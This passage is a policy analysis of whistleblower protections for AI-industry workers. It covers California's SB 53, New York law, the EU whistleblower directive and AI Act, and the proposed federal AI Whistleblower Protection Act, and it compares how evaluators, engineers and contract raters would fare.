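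SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, even when the danger is imminent. It also oddly omits the state's Office of Emergency Services from the list of places where an employee can report a catastrophic risk, although companies must report critical safety incidents to that office.

A report to the Attorney General is exempt from public records requests. The office must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill. The office may later pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must first consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but that list does not include the employee's identity.

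Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on the investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. This gives a junior evaluator a route to the board that she might otherwise lack.

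An employee may use the internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. If the company works out who she is and a court finds her belief sincere but unreasonable, SB 53 does not protect her. The law does not stop the company from trying to identify her, which is easier when the safety team is small.

### Contracts and remedies

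SB 53 forbids a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Unlike the first version, this wording clearly covers an individual NDA. The law also bars developers from making contracts that stop covered employees from reporting violations under section 1102.5. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by giving them written notice every year.

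A company can still forbid staff to criticise it in public. The law does not mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it would help someone who has left. The law also does not ban arbitration clauses.

If an employee sues, the court applies the same two-step test as in Devin Kim's case against xAI. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. If the order reinstated her, she would keep her salary during the lawsuit. Speed matters most to a researcher on an H-1B visa, who has little time to find a new sponsor.

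SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin expects this to cause more litigation, though employees can combine SB 53 with remedies under other California laws. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, but the civil penalty for retaliation remains $10,000.

### How the bill became narrower

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, describes a version that combined whistleblower protection with a plan for public computing. The bill's sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a dangerous product, but that their contracts might stop them from reporting it.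 The committee received no timely opposition.

By July, Wiener had added the transparency rules, following a report from experts Newsom had appointed. The main cuts to the whistleblower section came in early September, days before the final votes. Comparing the final text with the version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis shows what changed.

| | July 2025 version | Law as enacted |
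|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees and contractors | Covered employees only |
| Outside evaluators | Developers could not contractually stop them from reporting to the authorities | No provision |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Pattern of harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |

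The lower casualty threshold is the only change in the table that helps whistleblowers. The provision on outside evaluators would have let staff at organisations such as METR, which investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General whatever their contract with the developer said.

It is unclear who asked for the cuts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, reports that Wiener said he could not recall the details and that his office declined to name the people involved. Industry strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions, according to legislative records. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information.

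### Whether the protection is an illusion

Some early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, told Winshell that the narrower scope threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of the transparency advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger would cause enough damage.

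Parts of this criticism go too far. Winshell writes that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused death or injury. This confuses who is covered with what they may report. Most critical safety incidents do involve actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered. A covered employee may report a danger before anyone gets hurt. Rosenberg's crystal ball is also an exaggeration, since the employee needs reasonable cause, not proof, though she is right that the threshold invites argument.

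Gandhi defended the compromise by saying that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies. He also said the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. But the list of recipients already deals with most of the risk to trade secrets. A contractor who could report only to her managers or the government would not be free to give a model's design to a competitor.

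Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state did not need separate whistleblower rules for one industry, and that people could disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". The second point is fair, especially in research, where experts often disagree about risk. To support the first, the groups wrongly claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers fraud and breaches of securities rules, protects employees who report dangers to public health. Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025, before the cuts, that two people who usually oppose AI regulation, the investor Martin Casado and the policy writer Dean Ball, had reacted favourably to the bill.

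Anthropic listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its reasons for supporting SB 53, but the best argument for the law is its transparency rules. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid making materially false statements about these risks. Breaking any of these rules is now illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whether or not she works on safety. In 2024 Jacob Hilton, who signed the Right to Warn letter, worried about managers who rushed the tests their company had promised to run. If those tests are part of a large developer's published framework, any of its California employees can now report the broken promise to the Attorney General.

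"Illusory" is therefore the wrong word for what SB 53 gives safety staff. It is closer to the truth for contractors.

### Three people with the same evidence

In the earlier example, a San Francisco developer's model gives highly effective help with a biological weapon after a little jailbreaking. Here we assume that the company is a large frontier developer and that three people know about the problem before it releases the model.

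The first is the safety evaluator who ran the tests. She is almost certainly a covered employee, and the law covers expert-level help with a biological weapon. If she reasonably believes that the release creates a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one attack, she can tell her manager or the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it. Before 2026, it could probably have fired her for telling either. The law excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, so she should check that the model's answers go beyond that.

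The second person is a junior engineer who works on the chatbot's voice feature and reads the test results on an internal message board. She has the same evidence, but her job does not involve critical safety incidents, so SB 53 probably does not protect her if she reports the danger itself. She has to find a violation to report instead. Section 1102.5 would protect her report if the company's framework promised not to release such a model, or if its public safety report left out the result. She is the person least likely to have a lawyer, though she may need one to spot such a violation.

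The third person, a contract rater, receives the dangerous answer while grading the model. She works in California for an outsourcing company, like many of the GlobalLogic raters who do work for Google. SB 53 restricts the developer, which does not employ her, and she is not a covered employee. If she reports a violation to the state, section 1102.5 bars the outsourcing company from firing her for it, but may not stop the developer from asking the company to replace her on the project. An independent contractor would not have even that protection, though the Institute suggests someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

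### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version protected employees and contractors who blew the whistle, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, and signed a negotiated version in December.

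According to the San Francisco Public Press, New York's act as signed leaves whistleblowers to rely on the state's existing law. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects people who report what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to every industry and does not require that the danger involve 50 casualties or a particular kind of weapon, or that the person work in safety. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors.

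New York therefore protects more AI staff than California does, even though it left whistleblowers out of its AI law. The junior engineer could report the biological danger itself if she worked in her company's New York office. She would usually have to raise it with a supervisor before going to a public body, although the statute makes exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. The contract rater would have a weaker case, because the statute refers to the activities of the whistleblower's own employer, and the dangerous model belongs to that employer's client.

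### The European Union's whistleblower directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* explains. The directive does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a dangerous release may well be a breach. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, give the example of a developer with inadequate cybersecurity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI might have qualified for protection if he had written it while employed under an EU contract, after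 the new rules began to apply.

The directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, subcontractors' staff, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, former workers and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer reprisals. Koivula and Koch explain that EU law must govern the working relationship, but the worker's citizenship does not matter. The Sama workers in Nairobi who told Swedish newspapers about Meta's smart glasses would probably not qualify.

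Companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report to a public authority without telling their employer first.

EU law lets staff go to the press if they have reported to an authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, usually three months. They can also go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, such as irreversible damage, or if they have good reason to fear retaliation for reporting to the authority or to suspect that it is colluding with the company. The Right to Warn letter asked for a similar last resort but did not define when other processes had failed. A deadline makes that easier to judge, although member states have applied these conditions differently.

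The directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* adds that she is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google accused of taking confidential files, had no comparable protection for collecting evidence.

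The table compares the position of different people, assuming that each reasonably believes what she reports and goes to the right recipient.

| Person | California: lawful catastrophic danger | California: violation of SB 53 | New York: lawful public danger | EU: breach of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Junior engineer on another team | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
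| Rater employed by an outsourcing company | No | Against her own employer | Doubtful | Yes |
| Independent contractor | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Job applicant | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

The EU's protections look the best of the three, but they depend on national law. Member states had to adopt the Whistleblower Directive's rules by December 2021, and all had formally done so by July 2025. In 2024, the European Commission found that several states' laws fell short, including on protection from retaliation.

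### The EU's start date and the 2026 amendments

Whistleblower protection for reports of AI Act violations began on August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the act was published on July 24, and it took effect on July 27. It also amends two other regulations, but its title does not mention the whistleblower directive, so it appears to have left the August 2 date unchanged.

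The amendments still affect what people can report. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now apply only from December 2, 2027. Until then, an engineer who finds that such a system does not meet those duties may have no breach of the AI Act to report. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the delay matters less to staff at frontier AI companies.

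### Reporting to the EU AI Office

The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that people with a professional connection to a developer can use it, including contractors and shareholders. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, they can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Eucrim reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person reporting within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

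For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not automatically protect users from retaliation for their AI Act reports, so they had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Koivula and Koch think national authorities will probably offer stronger protection than the AI Office, because the directive works through national law.

Someone employed in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe, but the directive probably would not protect her job. California law probably would not either, because the AI Office is not a US federal authority and section 1102.5 covers only violations of American law.

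### Use of the laws in 2026

By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU was publicly known to have penalised an AI company for retaliating against a whistleblower under these rules. The year's best-known disputes did not test SB 53 in court. xAI fired Kim before the law took effect, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the three researchers whom OpenAI fired have not publicly described making a report that SB 53 would protect.

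Reports under the law are confidential, so people may have used it without anyone outside government knowing. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, with the information combined and anonymised. A low number of reports could mean that staff saw few dangers, that companies fixed problems internally, or that people were too afraid to report. The law does not require the summary to include how many people lost their jobs after reporting.

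## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, is a bill before Congress that would bar employers from punishing people who report serious AI dangers, security flaws or violations of federal law. It would give a junior engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model the same federal protection in every state. She currently has less protection in California than in New York, and little or none in most other states.

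Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, lead the House version, H.R. 3460, according to MeriTalk. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, said he had long worried that technology companies know far more about the harms of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025). The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, endorsed the bill in a letter with 21 other groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

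### Who could report what

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It sets no minimum size for the company or the model. An employer is anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work, so the bill would apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI. It would protect reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI;
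- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or near the state of the art.

The person needs only a reasonable belief that one of these has happened. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers the protection for reports of dangers the most important part of the bill, because the person need not identify a broken law. A junior engineer who reads alarming test results on a message board could report them even if her job does not involve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about weak security at OpenAI alleged no crime, but it fits the clause on security lapses.

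The list omits state law. An employee who reported that her company had broken its published safety framework, in violation of California's SB 53, would have no federal protection unless she could also point to a danger or a federal offence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose adding state AI laws. They want the bill to pass, preferably in a stronger form, and wrote their amendments, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

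### Where they could report it

Outside the company, people could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, an "appropriate regulatory official", or any member or committee of Congress. The United States has no dedicated AI regulator, so an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law might struggle to tell which official is appropriate. A member of Congress is the clearest choice, but few congressional offices employ anyone who could judge a technical warning.

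The bill protects internal reports to a supervisor or to "another individual working for the employer" who the whistleblower reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. This wording is broader than "another employee", the phrase in California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, and might include an outside auditor the company has hired. It would be harder to apply to an evaluator such as METR if the company does not pay the evaluator.

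The same wording creates a problem for contract staff. A rater employed by GlobalLogic could safely tell her own manager or the government that a Google model was dangerous. But the bill would not clearly protect her if she told the Google engineer best able to fix the model, because that engineer does not work for her employer.

### From complaint to judgment

The bill forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing someone for making a protected report, or discriminating against them in any other way. The ban still applies after the job has ended.

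A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow the procedure in a 2000 law for airline workers. The burdens of proof would be much the same as in Devin Kim's case under California law. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the whistleblower could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith.

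Gitau and colleagues read the bill as giving whistleblowers six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from learning the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a limit of ten years. But a whistleblower must complain to the department before she can sue, and the AI bill sets no deadline for that complaint other than the airline law's 90 days. A data labeller who spent four months looking for a lawyer could therefore lose her case years before the six-year limit. Congress could fix this by writing a longer deadline into the bill, as it did for Sarbanes-Oxley, which allows 180 days.

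Someone who wins would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses. No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration or mediation first. A company therefore could not use an arbitration clause to move a case like Kim's out of public view.

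### Where the bill stands

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. PolicySoup's legislative tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no hearing or other activity since then.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by filing nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the Senate received more than 200 amendments to the bill that day and ordered this one "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote.

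On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill. The committee said the text was based on its own version, finished on June 16, and the one the House passed on July 22. Grassley and Coons filed their amendment eight days after the committee finished its version, so the negotiators would have had to add it separately unless the House version already contained something similar. If S. 1792 does not pass in some form before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

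### Whether a lawful danger is too vague

An employer can ask a lawyer whether something is illegal, but experts disagree about whether a given model is dangerous. Safety researchers write about possible dangers every week, so a company could reasonably fear that almost any of their memos would count as a protected report, and that it would be sued whenever it dismissed one of them. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to SB 53. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, a guide from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, lists the ban on retaliation first among five things employers should know about the bill, and explains that the ban covers reports of dangers as well as breaches of law.

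Supporters reply that courts have had decades to work out what "substantial and specific danger" means, because the phrase already appears in the law protecting federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling the *Washington Post* that a shortage of officers was making parks and roads less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and ruled in 2010 that she had revealed a substantial and specific danger.

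An evaluator who finds, weeks before a model's release, that it gives effective help with a biological weapon would have a strong claim under that test. Jacob Coxon would have a weaker claim for his warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, even if he made it in a letter to a senator, because he did not identify a particular model or describe how the harm would happen. The standard is therefore less open-ended than employers fear, but it would also leave some of the most serious warnings unprotected.

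A better criticism is of the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains. Suppose an evaluator tells her manager about the biological danger and he fires her the next day. The company could argue that when she told him, it had not yet failed to respond to anything. Even weeks later, it could call some minor precaution an appropriate response.

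An employee would need only a reasonable belief that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that she would have to establish both. The wording also has some merit, because every frontier model carries some risk, and a company that finds a danger, adds safeguards and delays the release has behaved well. But protecting an employee who reports a danger that the company is already handling does the company little harm, because it keeps control of the release and loses only the power to punish her. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would protect the first warning, which is often the most useful one.

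### Journalists and safety organisations

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or to private safety organisations. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting someone who goes public if an internal or official report has not led to adequate action within a reasonable period, if there is an imminent and serious danger, or if she reasonably believes that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would not protect disclosures of classified information. They argue that companies could accept this in exchange for lighter regulation, since staff would be free to raise the alarm if something went wrong.

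In their guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch, two of the four people who wrote this proposal, advise legislators against attempting such protection. Their caution is understandable, since a fight over newspapers could defeat a bill that has support from both parties.

One substantive objection is that a regulator can keep a mistaken or dangerously detailed report confidential, but nobody can recall a newspaper article. Another is that the futility exception is very wide, because many employees who distrust their managers could claim it applies. A third is that "a reasonable period" would leave employees unsure how long to wait, unlike the European Union's usual three-month deadline.

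The case for protecting public disclosure is most convincing when the danger is imminent. If a company plans to release a dangerous model on Friday, an agency with no power to stop the release cannot help much, and a complaint to the Department of Labor would be about the employee's job, not the model. Congress could protect public disclosure in that situation alone and require the employee to leave out details that would help someone cause the harm.

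Safety organisations are different because they can keep secrets and judge technical claims. But if the law let staff consult any group that called itself a safety organisation, companies would have little control over where their designs went. A government list of approved organisations, with rules on storing information, would answer much of that objection, but neither the bill nor the amendments include one.

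### Trade secrets and security

Companies have a serious complaint about the list of recipients, which would let any employee or contractor send technical details to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Members' offices may not be secure enough to store a description of how to steal a model. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a company would have no remedy if a member read a secret aloud there. The bill does not require whistleblowers to use a secure channel or limit what they attach.

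The bill would also leave some whistleblowers exposed to trade secret lawsuits. The immunity in federal trade secret law applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. The bill would count a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation" for the purposes of its retaliation ban, but would not make that failure illegal. A researcher who sent a senator design details to explain a danger that broke no law could therefore keep her job and still be sued. Her employer might also argue that the bill did not protect her from dismissal, because it covers only a "lawful act".

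Congress could address both problems by extending the trade secret immunity to people who report AI violations and security lapses through a secure government office. That would give whistleblowers a reason to choose the safest route. The office would also need to keep their names confidential, which the bill does not require of anyone.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues describe this as an improvement made by the defence amendment. The larger gap is in protection for outside evaluators. An evaluator may see that a company has reported only its favourable test results or designed a test to make a model look weaker than it is. But her employer is the evaluation organisation, which often has an unpaid partnership with the AI company, so the ban on retaliation would not clearly apply to the AI company.

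Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would also define "employer" to include any entity whose written contract lets it influence that person's work. They point out that Congress has had to correct narrow definitions before. By 2010, the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries.

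Companies could object that the proposed definition is too broad, because business customers often sign agreements to try unreleased software and would also qualify. The amendment would cover organisations as well as individuals, so an evaluator could sue for retaliation if a company ended their partnership. Companies might respond by giving access to fewer evaluators, or only to those they expected to be friendly.

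Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the rule to people whom a company has engaged to test or audit its models or label data for them. The company could still end a partnership for ordinary reasons, but not because an evaluator had told the government that the published test results were false.

### Trading state laws for federal protection

Obernolte, who sponsors H.R. 3460, has also proposed whistleblower protection in a much larger package, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2. Section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", follows sections on transparency and on audits by independent organisations. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it resembles the Grassley bill in requiring only a reasonable belief, protecting both internal and external reports, and barring arbitration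 clauses signed before a dispute. They praise it only "to an extent" and consider the Grassley bill the strongest proposal.

The next part of Obernolte's draft is headed "Federalization and Federal Resources", which raises the question of whether federal law would override state law, known as pre-emption. AI companies have long wanted pre-emption because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as proposed by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican co-sponsor of S. 1792. That December, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to Congress to support Grassley's bill and oppose pre-emption.

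The main argument for a trade is that it might be the only way to pass anything. S. 1792 had support from both parties but still spent more than a year in committee. A package that also gave companies uniform rules would have more powerful backers. It would greatly benefit contractors in California and staff in states that protect only reports of illegal conduct.

The wording of the pre-emption clause would determine what other workers lose. A clause aimed at AI regulation would threaten SB 53 first. It might leave general employment laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 in force, but they could still become less useful. If Congress pre-empted SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports without replacing them, staff would have fewer violations to report under section 1102.5.

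S. 1792 contains no pre-emption clause, so it would add to state protections. It would therefore serve whistleblowers better than any compromise that exchanged federal whistleblower protection for pre-emption of state AI laws. If such a compromise is the only option, Congress could keep all state whistleblower laws in force and let people report breaches of the pre-empted state AI rules until federal rules replaced them.

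### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three other major proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes one of them, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI.

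A new regulator would give staff a specialist body to report to, which S. 1792 lacks. New legal duties would also let staff report more conduct as a violation of federal law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a company released one without approval, an employee protected by S. 1792 could report that violation without having to argue about how dangerous the model was. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would help less in this respect because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

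The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Staff could raise a concern with an official who already had access to the company's systems, and would less often need to take documents out of the building. But a nervous employee might avoid an evaluator whose office her manager could see. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. A regulator alone would not stop an employer from firing someone, so all three proposals would need to include a ban on retaliation or pass alongside one.

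### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor") that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

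The Accord's advantage is speed. Companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months, while S. 1792 had not advanced in a year and a half. A good auditor might also find evidence of a danger in the company's records before any employee had to risk her job by reporting it.

But an employee cannot sue over a promise that her company made to the president. If the company fired her for speaking to the auditor, she would need some other law to get her job back. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers that October, they could not use a voluntary agreement between companies and the government to test OpenAI's explanation in court. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

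The Accord and S. 1792 would work better together. An auditor hired under the Accord would probably count as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, so the bill could protect staff who truthfully answered the auditor's questions about a danger. If a company falsely told the public that it was keeping its commitments, that might also be a deceptive practice under federal consumer law, which an employee could report as a violation.

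### What would help a junior or precarious worker most

For someone without savings, getting wages back quickly matters more than winning a large sum years later. The bill borrows its procedure from an airline law that already has a form of interim reinstatement. If the Department of Labor investigates and finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it must order the employer to take the whistleblower back, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Gitau and colleagues nonetheless write that the bill provides relief only after a whistleblower has won, and they propose letting the authorities ask a court for a temporary order.

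The bill would probably adopt that rule, but Congress should state it, because the bill's list of remedies refers to people who prevail. Federal judges have also disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure. Federal mining law is more generous, allowing a miner who complains of retaliation over safety to get the job back during the case as long as the complaint is not frivolous.

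The department is supposed to finish its investigation within 60 days, though it often takes much longer. Even an order issued on time might come too late for someone on an H-1B visa, who generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor. Gitau and colleagues would let a whistleblower who presented credible evidence of retaliation stay and work in the country for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. Some people might file weak complaints to prolong their stay, but the requirement for documentary evidence of both the report and the employer's response should discourage most of them. For a junior researcher on a visa, permission to stay and work would probably help more than any other change.

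The rules on pay affect people very differently. The table compares a rater on $16 an hour with an engineer on Anthropic's estimated median pay of $557,000, half of it in equity. In this example, both win their cases after a year without work.

| | Rater | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Wages lost | $33,000 | $278,500 |
| Equity lost | None | $278,500 |
| Double back pay, wages only | $66,000 | $557,000 |
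| Double back pay, including equity | $66,000 | $1,114,000 |

Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that equity counts as pay, because courts have disagreed about whether it does. Without that change, the engineer would recover roughly what she lost, while the rater would receive twice her own loss. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy without equity covers only 20 to 30% of the harm. On the pay figures they cite, however, doubled wages would replace about 86 to 112% of a year's total pay, so their estimate fits only people whose unvested shares are worth far more than their salaries. Counting equity is fair, but it mainly helps well-paid staff.

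The rater would struggle to find a lawyer. Lawyers who are paid only if the client wins commonly take a third of the award. A third of the rater's $66,000 would not cover the cost of a federal trial, though a third of the engineer's award might. The bill would make her case worth taking by requiring the employer to pay her legal costs if she wins. It would not pay for legal advice before she speaks up, when she most needs to know whom she can safely tell. A publicly funded legal service could provide that advice.

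Reinstatement also does little for a rater if her contract was due to end in three weeks, or if Google can ask GlobalLogic to take her off the project. The proposal to treat a client as an employer would help her more than a larger award, because it would forbid Google, as well as GlobalLogic, from retaliating.

Several of the other amendments would help people who never go to court. One would make it illegal to use or threaten to use an NDA or non-disparagement agreement that a person could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report. S. 1792 only makes such terms unenforceable, which does little for a worker who thinks they bind her. Another would presume retaliation if the employer acted against the worker within 90 days of the report, as California already does. This would help workers who cannot see the company's messages about them.

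Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. California's limit is $10,000. A large fine would give a company a reason not to retaliate even when the worker's wages are too low to make a lawsuit expensive. Their proposed prison sentences are harder to defend. The maximum is one year for deliberate retaliation, but five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. The bill is mainly meant to protect such reports, so the five-year maximum would apply to many ordinary cases. Managers might then be afraid to dismiss anyone on a safety team, even for poor work.

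Neither the bill nor the amendments would pay whistleblowers a reward. The closest idea, letting a whistleblower's equity vest early, would not help contractors who have no equity. Congress could instead set aside part of any fine for the person who reported the problem. Because a case might take years, that person could also receive a few thousand dollars in the first month, which would help a rater, for example, cover rent and legal advice.
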